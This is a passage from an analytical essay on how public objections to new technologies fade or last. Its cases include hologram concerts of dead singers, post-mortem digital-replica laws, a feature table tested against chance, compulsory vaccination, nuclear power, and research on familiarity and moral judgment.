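Whitney Houston's relatives disagreed about her hologram. Her estate had stopped an earlier hologram duet on the television show *The Voice*. According to KQED, Houston's sister-in-law and executor, Pat Houston, said at the time that the singer's fans deserved "perfection", a complaint about quality. The estate then produced a full show with the company BASE Hologram, and the tour opened in England on 25 February 2020. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Whitney Houston hologram tour kicks off at just the right time*, Pat Houston said the show was in the spirit of Whitney, and she said elsewhere that the singer had wanted to do such a show. Houston's cousin Dionne Warwick wanted to stop the tour. "They are NOT going on tour with it,"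 she said, in a press report reposted by Viral Dice's *Whitney Houston hologram tour fan reaction* (2020). Tickets for the opening night were still available, according to the same report.

*Whitney Houston Hologram Tour ‘Desperate Grab For Money” Fans Say* (Black America Web, 2020) quotes the radio host Jason King, who had a more specific worry. Houston had not always seemed in control of her image or her money in life, and he feared that she was being "exploited all over again". Many reviewers were hostile for other reasons. Levine (2020), in *The Whitney Houston Hologram Tour*, noted that The Guardian had called the show "ghoulish" and the Daily Mail "a farrago", though he called it "okay" in his own headline. The pandemic closed theatres across Europe within weeks, so the tour never had a fair commercial test. The show reopened in a Las Vegas casino in 2021.

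In October 2018, Amy Winehouse's father, Mitch, announced that BASE would project her image on stage with a live band, on a tour to raise money for the foundation set up in her name. He wanted the company to reproduce her performances accurately (WGBH, 2018). Waite (2019) reported in *The Amy Winehouse hologram tour is being put 'on hold'* that some fans who had never seen her perform were excited, while others said she wouldn't have approved and asked people to let her rest. In February 2019 BASE postponed the tour despite her father's consent, citing "unique challenges and sensitivities" (Fortune, 2019). Waite guessed that the hostile reaction contributed.

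Polls from this period measured interest more than disapproval. YouGov's *The majority of Brits wouldn't want to go to a concert* reports that 69% of Britons would not consider seeing a hologram perform and 10% would consider paying to. For the United States, Statista's *Share of U.S. adults who would be interested in seeing a hologram* (2018) gives YouGov figures showing that 36% of adults were not at all interested and 10% were very interested. Still, 10% of British adults is around five million people, enough to fill a theatre for years.

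### ABBA's avatars

ABBA stopped making music together in 1982. For their virtual show, all four members performed every song over five weeks in front of 160 cameras, and the visual effects company Industrial Light & Magic used the recordings to animate younger versions of them.

*Holographic ABBA* analyses 34,478 online comments made between the show's announcement in September 2021 and April 2022, before anyone had seen it. Some people called the avatars creepy and complained of their "dead" eyes. Others accused the band of greed, or resented paying concert prices to watch what they considered a film. One asked why ABBA needed a hologram when they were "alive not dead". Many fans were delighted. Because the researchers sorted the comments into themes, their results don't show how common each view was.

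ABBA Voyage opened in May 2022, in an arena built for it in east London, and critics mostly loved it. By April 2026 it had received four million visitors, including repeat visits, according to Lost45's *4/12/26-ABBA Voyage News* (2026). Sound Diplomacy's *ABBA Voyage Releases 2025 Economic and Social Impact Findings*, which the consultants produced with the show, credits it with £2.06 billion in turnover across the British economy and reports that 18% of its first 3.5 million visitors came from abroad.

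None of this shows that the hostile commenters changed their minds. They may have stayed home while other people bought the tickets. Some had judged a short promotional clip, and the finished show may have fixed the stiff faces they complained about.

### Ghoulishness and consent

One critic might find it ghoulish to put a dead woman on stage even if she had signed a contract, while another might find the show beautiful but want it stopped because she never agreed to it. Asking whether the singer's signed permission would change their minds would easily tell them apart. "Ghoulish" can also describe a reaction to a lifelike face that looks slightly wrong. People had this reaction to ABBA's avatars, so it doesn't depend on anyone being dead, and better graphics might remove it.

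ABBA Voyage and Miku's concerts avoid both objections. The members of ABBA are alive and helped make their avatars. Miku cannot die or refuse permission, and the actress who supplied her voice agreed to do so. The success of these shows is good evidence that many people will pay to watch a projected singer and can enjoy a concert without a living one on stage. It isn't evidence that people who were offended by Houston's tour would come to accept it. Because the shows avoid both objections, we also can't use them to tell which one matters more to audiences.

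Shakur's performance is more informative on this point, since he was dead and had never agreed to it, and the crowd and most viewers enjoyed it anyway. But it lasted only two songs at a festival, and nobody had to buy a ticket just to see him. University of South Florida's *Reviving legends* (2026) summarises a study of 308 people in which acceptance of such concerts depended more on whether the performance felt respectful and morally appropriate than on novelty or nostalgia. A show could fail to feel respectful because of a durable moral objection or because it is unfamiliar, so the finding doesn't separate the two. People who like the idea of a show may also be more likely to call it respectful.

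Houston's relatives argued partly about what she would have wanted, and she had left no public instructions to settle it. Performers can leave such instructions, as the actor Robin Williams did when he restricted the use of his image for 25 years after his death in 2014.

### Laws on replicas of the dead

New York's 1903 privacy statute protected only the living. In November 2020 the state created a right of publicity that lasts for 40 years after death, including a rule about digital replicas, which are computer-made likenesses or voices of real people. Ochoa, in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, calls the replica rule the first of its kind in the country. But under the wording in the New York State Senate's *Right of publicity* (2022), producers who put a dead singer's replica on stage without permission were liable only if the public was likely to think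 that the heirs had authorised it, and they could avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer.

New York's legislature removed the disclaimer provision in an act that took effect when the governor signed it on 11 December 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025), producers who knowingly use an unauthorised replica of a dead performer in a film, a sound recording or a live performance of music are liable even if they openly admit it. They owe the injured party $2,000 or the actual loss, whichever is higher, plus any profits. The act also no longer requires a replica to be realistic enough to pass for a real performance, only to be a highly realistic and readily identifiable likeness. Debevoise & Plimpton's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025) describes a companion law that since June 2026 has required advertisers to disclose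 AI-generated performers.

Consent must come from whoever the performer left the right to, by contract or in a will. If the performer left no instructions, the right passes to the legal heirs, and those who hold at least 51% of it can decide. A cousin in Warwick's position would have no veto unless she had inherited a controlling share. The heirs must register their claim with the state before they can sue over a use. The right ends if the performer did not transfer it and has no surviving heirs.

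Counsel Stack's *Right of publicity* lists the exemptions, including parody, criticism, news, documentaries and biographical drama. A producer may also show dead performers as themselves, even with some fiction added, "except in a live performance of a musical work". So a film about a singer's life could use her replica without asking her heirs, but a concert could not.

Ochoa, writing before the 2025 changes, pointed out that New York's 2020 act applies only to people who lived in the state when they died and who died on or after 29 May 2021. He believes that film studios accepted the act partly because it left out earlier deaths. The 2025 act did not change that date, so the law gives no rights to the heirs of Shakur, Houston or Winehouse.

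California already protected a person's name and likeness on products and in advertising for 70 years after death. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836*, which the governor approved in September 2024, extended the protection to digital replicas. According to Wolff's *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law*, anyone who makes or distributes a replica in an "expressive audiovisual work or sound recording" without the rights holder's consent can owe $10,000 or more. The exemptions again include news, satire and documentaries. A court might apply the law to a projected concert because it plays a recording, but the quoted phrase, unlike New York's wording, does not mention live performance.

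Both states have answered the objection about consent by letting heirs consent for the dead. That would stop a stranger from touring with a dead singer's image, but Winehouse's father supported her tour, so it would not have satisfied the fans who thought she would have hated the idea. New York's 1903 law required the written consent of the person in the picture, which someone who has already died cannot give.

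### The shows by 2026

It is too early to say whether either objection will last. Miku's concerts are 17 years old, and full-length tours by dead singers began only around 2018. By comparison, critics took about a century to accept that photographs could be art. The Christian Science Monitor's *Buddy Holly's back as a touring hologram. But is it live music* (2019) reported that fans were "snapping up" tickets to see the dead perform. No tour built around a dead singer has since come near ABBA's attendance, though the pandemic and ABBA's much larger budget make the comparison unfair. In 2025, visitors to *Elvis Evolution*, a London attraction, complained that they had expected a lifelike digital Elvis and got mostly old footage.

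Producers with living stars seem more confident. The rock band Kiss ended its farewell concert in December 2023 by introducing avatars of its members, who had agreed to a future show. London Box Office (*Abba Arena*) was selling ABBA Voyage tickets for November 2026. If ABBA's show continues after its members die, it will feature dead performers who agreed to appear, and a lack of consent could not explain why audiences stayed away.

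## Which features separated the objections that faded from those that lasted

The histories of these disputes suggest several early signs that might have helped a forecaster predict how each would end. One is whether people objected to the technology itself or only to a particular use of it. The women who sued over stolen portraits, for example, had nothing against cameras. Other possible signs are whether critics called the technology unnatural, as they did with IVF, and whether the objection rested on a doctrine, as the Vatican's did with embryos. It is easy to find a case that fits any one of these signs, so a fair comparison has to check every sign against every objection.

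### Fourteen objections and seven features

The five histories contain fourteen main objections. The table gives the outcome of each and codes it on seven features that people could mostly have seen at the time:

- One use: the objector accepts other uses of the technology.
- No consent: somebody uses or harms a particular person without that person's agreement.
- Deception: somebody misleads the audience or the customer.
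- Not for sale: somebody sells a thing that many people think nobody should sell, even willingly.
- Doctrine: a church or profession teaches a rule that supports the objection. A union's pay demand doesn't count, and neither does a law passed in response to the objection.
- Needy users: people whom the public pities, such as dying patients or childless couples, visibly benefit from the technology.
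- Unnatural: the objector's stated reason is that the technology offends against nature, God or the dead.

A dash means no, and a question mark means a reasonable person could fill in the cell the other way. The consent cell is a no where the two sides disagree about whether there is a victim.

| Objection | Outcome | One use | No consent | Deception | Not for sale | Doctrine | Needy users | Unnatural |
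|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing people is impious | Faded | – | – | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Photographs are not art | Faded | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Advertisers use portraits without asking | Settled by a rule | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Records will end amateur music | Faded | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Records take musicians' pay | Settled by a rule | yes? | – | – | – | – | – | – |
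| Recordings pose as live performances | Lasted | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Transplants break up the body | Faded | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Brain-dead donors are still alive | Lasted | yes | no? | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Nobody should sell organs | Lasted | yes | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| IVF may harm the child | Faded | – | no? | – | – | – | yes | – |
| IVF is unnatural | Faded | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
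| Clinics discard embryos | Lasted | yes? | no? | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Shows with dead singers are ghoulish | Open, counted as faded | yes | – | – | – | – | – | yes? |
| Dead singers never agreed to perform | Partly settled by a rule | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sorted correctly, out of 14 | | 12 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The scores in the last row count both lasting and rule-settled objections as not having faded, because people still object when somebody breaks the rule. This gives seven objections that faded and seven that did not. The objection that shows with dead singers are ghoulish is undecided, but it counts as faded for now because no law or organisation has taken it up.

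A yes for "one use", "consent", "deception" or "sale" counts as correct if the objection lasted, while a yes for "unnatural" counts as correct if it faded. "Doctrine" and "needy users" each classify seven objections correctly, whether a yes is taken to predict that the objection lasted or that it faded.

### Brain death and embryos

The consent cells are hardest to fill in the rows on brain death and embryos. Suppose a woman signs a card agreeing to give her organs after her death, and a surgeon later takes her heart while a ventilator keeps her breathing. People who accept brain death as death think she consented, but people who reject it think the surgeon killed her, which she never agreed to. So we can't say whether she consented without first deciding whether she was dead, which is what the two sides disagree about. Similarly, a clinic that discards an embryo has wronged somebody without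 consent only if an embryo is a person.

The consent column classifies nine objections correctly if both of these cells are no, and eleven if both are yes. But anyone who counts the embryo as an unconsenting person should probably also count the future child in Kass's early argument, since doctors were choosing unknown hazards for that child. That objection faded, so counting the child lowers the score from eleven to ten.

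The brain death and embryo objections have the same entries in all seven columns, and both lasted. In both disputes, people disagree about whether a being counts as a living person. Neither more evidence that the treatment works nor a consent form settles that question. This disagreement may be why both objections lasted, but none of the columns records it.

### Which features sorted well

The one-use column classified the most objections correctly, with twelve right. All five objections to a technology as a whole faded, and all seven objections that did not fade were to a particular use. The column is wrong about Baudelaire, whose objection faded even though he objected only to calling photographs art. It is also wrong, for now, about the objection that using dead singers is ghoulish. If that objection lasts, the column will have thirteen right.

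Objections that a technology was unnatural or impious all faded among the general public, if we include the one about dead singers. The column for this feature misses three objections that faded but rested on other grounds: that photographs weren't art, that records would end amateur music, and that IVF might harm the child. It classifies the other eleven correctly, but that isn't independent support for the one-use column. The two columns have opposite answers in eleven of the fourteen rows, because people who call a technology unnatural usually object to every use of it.

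Consent classified only nine objections correctly, but both objections with a clear yes on consent ended in a rule. Of the seven objections that did not fade, consent correctly sorted six into those settled by a rule and those that lasted, missing only the musicians' pay. This makes sense because a person who can refuse can also agree, and a legislature can write a law requiring her consent. But seven cases are few, and a coin flip would separate them as well one time in eight.

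Deception and sale each have only one yes, so neither could have scored more than eight. Roth offers some evidence about sales from outside the table, pointing out that gifts people admire often become repugnant when someone adds money. Roth gives payment to birth mothers as an example where the objection lasted. But people once objected to life insurance on similar grounds, and most have stopped. Roth also warns that repugnance is hard to predict, because people judge similar things differently. For example, French courts upheld bans on dwarf tossing because they considered it an affront to human dignity, while wife carrying has a world championship.

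Doctrine predicted public opinion no better than chance. It better predicted who would still object after everyone else had stopped, such as the Amish on photographs and the Vatican on IVF. Even then it isn't reliable, since the Jehovah's Witnesses dropped their teaching against transplants after thirteen years.

Users' need for a technology can't explain why some objections to it lasted and others faded, because the need is the same in each case. All three objections to transplants, for instance, concern the same patients. Who benefits may affect how fierce a dispute gets. The Belfer Center's *Innovation and Its Enemies*, which describes Calestous Juma's 2016 book on nearly 600 years of technological controversy, reports that tension rises when people expect a few to gain while the risks fall on many. But that claim is about the strength of opposition, and even fierce objections can fade.

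The objection that photographs are not art and the musicians' complaint about pay have identical entries in every column, yet the first faded and the second ended in a rule, so no combination of these features could have told them apart. The obvious difference is that record companies could settle the musicians' complaint by paying them, while payment could not have settled Baudelaire's objection to photography. An eighth column for this difference would fit both cases, but only because it was chosen with their outcomes already known.

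### How well a coin would have done

If somebody filled a column by tossing a coin for each of the fourteen objections, the tosses could match or miss the outcomes in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, equally likely ways. Exactly eleven tosses would match in 364 of those ways, twelve in 91, thirteen in 14, and all fourteen in one, so at least eleven would match in 470.

A column that got at least eleven wrong would be just as useful, since a forecaster could reverse it, which is how "unnatural" came to count as a sign of fading. Counting these columns too doubles the number of ways to 940, which is 5.7% of 16,384. A column filled in by coin toss would therefore look this good about one time in seventeen.

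But the table has seven columns. A column filled in by coin toss has a 94.3% chance of falling short of eleven correct answers, so the chance that seven independent ones all fall short is 0.943⁷, or about 66%. That leaves about a 34% chance that at least one worthless feature sorts eleven or more objections correctly, so the eleven correct answers in the "unnatural" column are weak evidence.

The one-use column's twelve correct answers are better evidence. Coin flips would get twelve or more right, in one direction or the other, 1.3% of the time, and at least one of seven sets of flips would do so about 9% of the time. That would be mildly encouraging if seven were the true number of tries, but other features are easy to think of, such as whether the objectors were rich, whether newspapers took their side, or whether a trade stood to lose money. With twenty features, the chance that at least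 one would get eleven or more right by luck is 69%.

But overlap between the columns makes a lucky success somewhat less likely than these figures suggest. Political scientists argue about a similar problem in qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of yes-or-no features that go with an outcome across a small set of cases. In 2011, Marx and Dusa published tables of how many cases a researcher needs for a given number of features to avoid finding patterns in random data. Mkrtchyan and Thiem dispute those limits.

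### Survivors, hindsight and counting

All five technologies in the table survived, which is a serious problem for its best feature. An objection to a whole technology can succeed only by stopping the technology, and the table leaves out every technology that was stopped. If most people had come to agree that photography was impious, for example, photography would have no long history to include. We would therefore expect the whole-technology objections in the table to have faded even if, in general, such objections succeed half the time.

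Some proposals did fail this way. Roth describes a U.S. government-funded market in which traders would have bet on events related to terrorism. Officials scrapped it in July 2003 after senators condemned it as trading in death. Nobody had time to get used to it, so we don't know whether the objection would have faded. Human cloning may turn out to be similar. The table can suggest which objections fade once a technology has succeeded, but it can't help predict whether one will succeed.

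Hindsight is a further weakness, because the features come from the histories they are supposed to explain. The table has a consent column because Abigail Roberson's case led to a law about consent. Hindsight also affects how people fill in the cells. Petrillo's ban on making records looks like an objection to the technology, but the union's earlier attempt to keep records off the radio suggests that it objected mainly to commercial use. The table marks the ban "yes" under "one use", which is the answer that fits the pattern.

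The embryo row has the same problem. Clinics can offer IVF without discarding embryos, but many patients would regard discarding them as part of the treatment. If both cells changed to "no", the one-use column would fall from twelve to ten, and a coin does that well 18% of the time. With seven coins, at least one would do so 75% of the time. A better test would use coders who had read the early arguments and didn't know how the disputes ended, but they would be hard to find because the acceptance of IVF is so widely known.

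The count of fourteen objections is also somewhat arbitrary, since anyone can split an objection or merge two. The row on unauthorised portraits covers advertisers but leaves out people who hated being photographed in the street, most of whom stopped objecting. The row on impiety combines most believers, who stopped objecting, with the Amish and Hutterites, who didn't. If the street objectors had their own row, and the Amish and Hutterites had another, the one-use column would get both wrong. The street objection was to one use and faded, while the Amish objection was to all photographs of people and lasted. The column would then be right on twelve of sixteen rows, and a coin does that well 7.7% of the time instead of 1.3%.

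Dividing the objections in other ways would add successes to the column. For example, the composers' complaint about unpaid copying, which the royalty settled, would count as one if it had its own row.

### Compulsory vaccination

Two disputes not in the table offer a rough check. Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853 and tightened enforcement in 1867, with prosecutions and fines for parents who refused. *An 'arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination'* (Newsom Kerr, 2025) describes how badly doctors misjudged the opposition. In 1857 the government's chief medical adviser, John Simon, called one prominent opponent "a kind of literary fossil" and didn't think him worth answering. A Scottish doctor expected the movement to collapse by itself.

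Opposition to vaccination grew as the practice became more familiar. The share of infants who went unvaccinated rose from under 5% in 1873 to about a third by the end of the century. In Leicester in 1885 a crowd of at least 80,000 watched protesters hang an effigy of Edward Jenner, who had introduced the vaccine.

In Gloucester, for example, the local authority stopped prosecuting parents for not vaccinating their children in 1887, and within a decade nearly 85% of the city's children were unvaccinated. Smallpox arrived in 1896, infected at least 1,981 people and killed 434. Door-to-door volunteers carried out nearly 35,000 vaccinations in two months, in a city of 42,000. Yet at the next election, leading anti-vaccination candidates won every contested seat on the council, and more than 80% of Gloucester's infants went unvaccinated throughout the 1920s.

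The one-use feature predicts this correctly if we treat the objection as one to compulsion. Newsom Kerr reports that prosecutions won the movement much of its sympathy, and people who accepted vaccination could still dislike seeing parents fined. But John Gibbs, the hydropath whom Simon dismissed, thought that vaccination caused disease and didn't prevent smallpox. An observer coding Gibbs's objection in 1857 would have classed it as opposition to the whole technology and expected it to fade, as Simon did. The feature helps only if a forecaster knows which version of an objection will attract followers.

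In 1898 Parliament tried to settle the dispute over compulsory vaccination by letting parents claim an exemption if they satisfied a magistrate that they had a conscientious objection. Dr Francis Bond, who led the campaign for vaccination, supported the exemption because he thought prosecutions gave his opponents martyrs. In 1907 a bill proposed replacing the magistrate's approval with a sworn declaration costing at most one shilling and sixpence, according to *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907). Compulsory vaccination ended in 1948.

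Requiring consent settled Roberson's complaint because a flour company could easily use a different face. A vaccination programme needs nearly every child, so each exemption makes it less effective. Consent will probably settle an objection only where the technology can work without the people who refuse.

Some people at the time expected habit to end the dispute. In *The British Attitude Towards Vaccination Laws* (1913), a writer signing as "a cynical observer" argued that people resist compulsion until the state has enforced it strictly enough to make it a habit, as it had with compulsory schooling. Britain never fully tested this, because many local authorities stopped prosecuting.

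The United States still requires vaccination for school, with exemptions, and some people still object. CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low* reports that 4.2% of kindergartners had exemptions in the 2025–26 school year, up from 3.6% a year earlier and the fourth record in a row. Most were for nonmedical reasons. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes a major resurgence of measles over the same period.

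In *One Year In* (2026), a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health poll of 2,205 US adults, 77% still said that parents should have to vaccinate their children for school. But the share calling childhood vaccines very safe fell from 70% in 2022 to 57% in 2026, close to the 54% of 2019. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reports that attitudes are less favourable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. A vaccine's benefit also gets harder to see as the disease becomes rarer. A supporter in Bond's time remarked that the ordinary man had probably never seen a case of smallpox.

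### Nuclear power

The two best features give opposite predictions for nuclear power. Opponents mostly object to reactors as such rather than to one use of them, which predicts that the objection will fade. But their main reasons are accidents and waste rather than a belief that splitting atoms is unnatural, which predicts that it will last.

In Gallup's polling, American opposition to nuclear energy has neither steadily faded nor steadily grown. *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 57% of adults favoured nuclear energy in 1994, opinion was evenly split in 2001, 62% were in favour in 2010, a majority was opposed in 2016, and 61% were in favour in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at the 2010 result would have thought the objection was fading, and one who looked only at 2016 would have thought it was growing. *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*, a page by the industry's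 trade body, the World Nuclear Association, includes a longer series in which support rose more steadily, from about half in the 1980s and 1990s to three-quarters in 2024.

Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults in March about building a nuclear plant in their own area, and 53% were opposed, down from 63% in 2001. Strong opposition fell from 44% to 34%. Opposition seems to be fading slowly, but 60% of men were in favour, compared with only 31% of women. Men and women have lived with nuclear power for equally long, so familiarity can't explain a gap of that size.

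Nuclear power also partly avoids survivorship bias, because some countries gave it up. Decades of organised opposition to the whole technology succeeded in Germany, which closed its last reactors in April 2023.

Gallup links the swings in American opinion on nuclear power partly to the cost of energy. Opposition peaked in 2016, when gas was cheap, and support recovered as inflation rose after 2021. Someone coding the objections when the first reactors opened in the 1950s could not have known what gas would cost in 2016.

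## What familiarity does to moral judgment

Psychologists have found several ways in which familiarity can weaken an objection without anyone showing that it was wrong. Nobody answered Joseph Weber's claim that canned music corrupts taste, for example, but audiences got used to recorded music and eventually hardly anyone made the claim. In contrast, researchers answered the fear that IVF would harm children by studying the children.

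### Liking the familiar and approving of what exists

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, invented characters that looked Chinese, and photographs of strangers, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. People liked the faces they had seen most often and guessed that the most frequent words meant something good. Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect, because people had learned nothing else about the faces or words.

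In 2009 Scott Eidelman and colleagues described existence bias, the tendency to treat something's existence as evidence that it is good. In a later study, people rated acupuncture more favourably when they believed it was older, much as Smiley and Fisher's participants preferred technologies they thought had existed before they were born. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports that the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified as more Republican, whom the researchers expected to resist change more. If people who resist change generally favour long-standing practices, those most opposed to a new technology may become its strongest defenders once it is well established.

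More recent experiments point the same way. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (2025) reports six, with 4,629 participants in total. According to Neuroscience News' *Resistance to New Rules Fades Once They’re in Place*, people resisted a policy more when the researchers described it as planned than when they described it as having been in place for a year. Since only the description differed, participants can't have learned from experience that the policy was harmless. The researchers think that people focus on what they will personally lose when a policy is planned, and do so less once it exists.

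### Rationalising what has happened

People may also talk themselves into accepting something because they have to live with it. Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) looked for this in the days around three real changes.

The first change was San Francisco's 2014 ban on plastic water bottles. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that Laurin recruited residents through a Facebook page and surveyed 29 of them the day before the ban and 50 the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favorably. Both groups were small and made up of different people, so the result proves little by itself.

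The second study was better designed. Laurin surveyed 248 smokers in Ontario, which banned smoking in public parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. They had already told her how often they smoked in those places, and she asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and the other 121 two days after it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, the first group gave the same answer as before, while the second remembered smoking there less often than they had originally reported. The second group seem to have made the ban easier to bear by deciding that they were giving up little.

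Laurin then asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, in the week before his inauguration and just after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about him as had become more negative. This held even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and who disapproved of how he had handled the inauguration. But a shift over a few days doesn't show that people will come to accept something over years, and opposition to Trump didn't disappear.

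People may start rationalising before the change happens. *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo* describes a survey of 288 people before the 2000 presidential election, in which researchers varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. People who cared about the result found a candidate more desirable when he seemed more likely to win. This line of research draws partly on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency. After a failed replication of a classic dissonance experiment, *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) raised substantial concerns about the reliability of the method behind it. Laurin used a different method, so these concerns are more relevant to why people rationalise than to whether they do.

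### Stockholm's congestion charge

Laurin's studies lasted weeks. Stockholm provides evidence over years. In January 2006, the city began charging drivers to cross into its centre at busy times. The mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce such a charge, but the Green party then demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government, and the city had to hold one.

*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys, each of at least 1,600 people, that asked how residents would vote in a referendum on Stockholm's congestion charge. Excluding "don't know" answers, support fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% in 2005, just before a trial of the charge began. By April 2006, four months into the trial, support was 53%, and in that September's referendum 53% of voters chose to keep the charge. Support was 65% in 2007 and 68% in 2011.

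Traffic into the centre had fallen by about 22% and congestion by 30 to 50%, and most commentators assumed that drivers had seen the charge work. But the public's belief in these effects rose only a little in 2006 and by 2010 had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Support rose in every group. Among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, the share in favour more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid it often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

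Many supporters also forgot that they had objected. Between 2005 and 2006, the share of all respondents who would vote yes rose by 19 points, but when surveyors asked in 2007, only 13% said they had become more positive in 2006.

One of Eliasson's two main explanations is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Drivers saw the congestion charge as a loss in 2005, but by 2007 they would have seen the return of traffic jams as one. On this account, the same bias produced both the opposition and the later approval, so the approval was no better informed than the opposition.

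He prefers an explanation that starts with moralisation, the process by which people come to judge a practical matter as right or wrong. Supporters presented the charge as a duty to the environment. Opponents called it unfair to the poor, and undemocratic because the mayor had broken his promise. Support fell furthest among people who wouldn't have to pay. After the referendum, all the parties accepted the charge, politicians earmarked the revenue for a motorway, and the argument turned to prices and road building. If he is right, familiarity wasn't the only cause, because the residents' vote answered the complaint about democracy, and that part of the opposition was closer to being settled by a rule than to fading.

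Support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose by 19 points during a temporary trial that voters could end, so resignation can't fully explain the increase. Self-selection also isn't much of a problem in this case, because the city charged willing and unwilling drivers alike, whereas people choose to ride in driverless cars.

### Where opposition lasted or grew

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed residents by post before and after, and found that attitudes improved there too. They concluded that the main cause was status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the existing arrangement, and that none of the improvement came from benefits being larger than people expected. Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reached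 a similar conclusion from four cities.

But in September 2014, after twenty months of paying the charge, 57% of Gothenburg's voters opposed it. The politicians kept it and raised the peak price the following January, and support fell. *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges* (Börjesson, 2017) reports that support also fell in Stockholm after a 2016 increase. Börjesson suggests that people lost trust in the charge, saw little effect on traffic, disliked the rail projects it paid for, and came to see it as just another tax. Living with the charge gave people in Gothenburg time to find better reasons for objecting to it.

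Whether people think a decision is final also seems to matter. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told some participants that a restriction on their freedom was certain to take effect and others that it might not. Relative to a comparison group, the first group viewed the restriction more favourably and the second viewed it less favourably.

New York City's congestion charge, which began in January 2025, was a natural test of the claim that people would warm to it. In December 2024, 51% of voters across the state opposed the charge and 29% supported it, according to a Siena College poll reported by NY1 (2025). In March, 40% wanted to eliminate it and 33% wanted to keep it. The apparent drop in opposition is hard to interpret because the pollsters had stopped asking whether people supported the charge and instead asked whether it should stay or go. Later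 answers to the same question showed no steady improvement. Siena College (2025) found that voters favoured ending the charge by 41% to 39% in May and by 44% to 37% in June. Three-quarters of Republicans wanted to end it. President Trump was trying to revoke it by then, as The Hill's *New York support for congestion pricing rises as Trump moves against policy* reported, so opponents had good reason to think it might not last.

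An early rise in approval can also precede a long dispute. The Association for Psychological Science's article reports that support for abortion rights increased in the year after the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*. Opponents kept campaigning until the court overturned the decision in 2022. As with Victorian vaccination, organised opponents did not get used to the practice even after many years.

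### Hearing about the same wrong repeatedly

Opinions about a road charge mix moral and practical judgments. To isolate moral judgment, the psychologist Daniel Effron had people read descriptions of plain wrongdoing and varied only how often they read them. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants, who judged a misdeed less severely after reading the same description several times.

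The participants read the repeated descriptions minutes apart, which isn't how people normally follow the news. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) therefore texted headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, to 607 American adults as they went about their lives. After 15 days, these adults rated the misdeeds they had already read about as less unethical than new ones.

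Participants also thought the repeated headlines were more likely to be true, so doubt about the reports doesn't explain why they judged the companies less harshly. According to Vanderbilt University (2023), where two of the researchers worked, repetition made people less angry, and the less angry they were, the less unethical they judged the act.

Repetition has a small effect on moral judgment. In one experiment with 1,003 people, the average unethicality rating was 68.65 for repeated misdeeds and 70.52 for new ones. Participants still considered the repeated misdeeds unethical. The drop of about two points might grow over years of exposure or level off, and a two-week experiment is too short to show which. The experiments also repeated descriptions of misdeeds, whereas people who live with a technology see it in use.

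### How much fading proves

Mere exposure, existence bias and rationalisation can weaken sound objections as well as unsound ones, so an objection's fading is only weak evidence that it was mistaken. The strength of that evidence depends on how often sound and unsound objections each fade.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an objection is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Suppose also that unsound objections fade 90% of the time and sound ones 80% of the time. If the objection fades, the forecaster should raise the probability that it was unsound from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If sound objections faded only 30% of the time, the probability would rise to 75%. Nobody knows the real rates, but the Swedish surveys suggest the two rates are fairly close for road charges, since approval rose even among people who saw no benefit.

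Before Stockholm's congestion charge trial, residents feared crowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, which mostly didn't happen. Eliasson thinks learning this may explain some of the rise in support, but not the large rise among people the charge never affected.

### The reversal test

Philosophers have proposed a way to look for bias in an objection while the technology is still new. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, were writing about people who thought that raising human intelligence by safe genetic engineering would do more harm than good. Their test works as follows:

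1. Identify the quantity that the objector doesn't want to increase, such as intelligence.
2. Ask whether reducing it would also make things worse overall.
3. An objector who says yes must think that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it.
4. Few levels in a wide range can have that property, so the objector owes a reason for thinking that the present one does.
5. An objector who can't give one is probably showing status quo bias.

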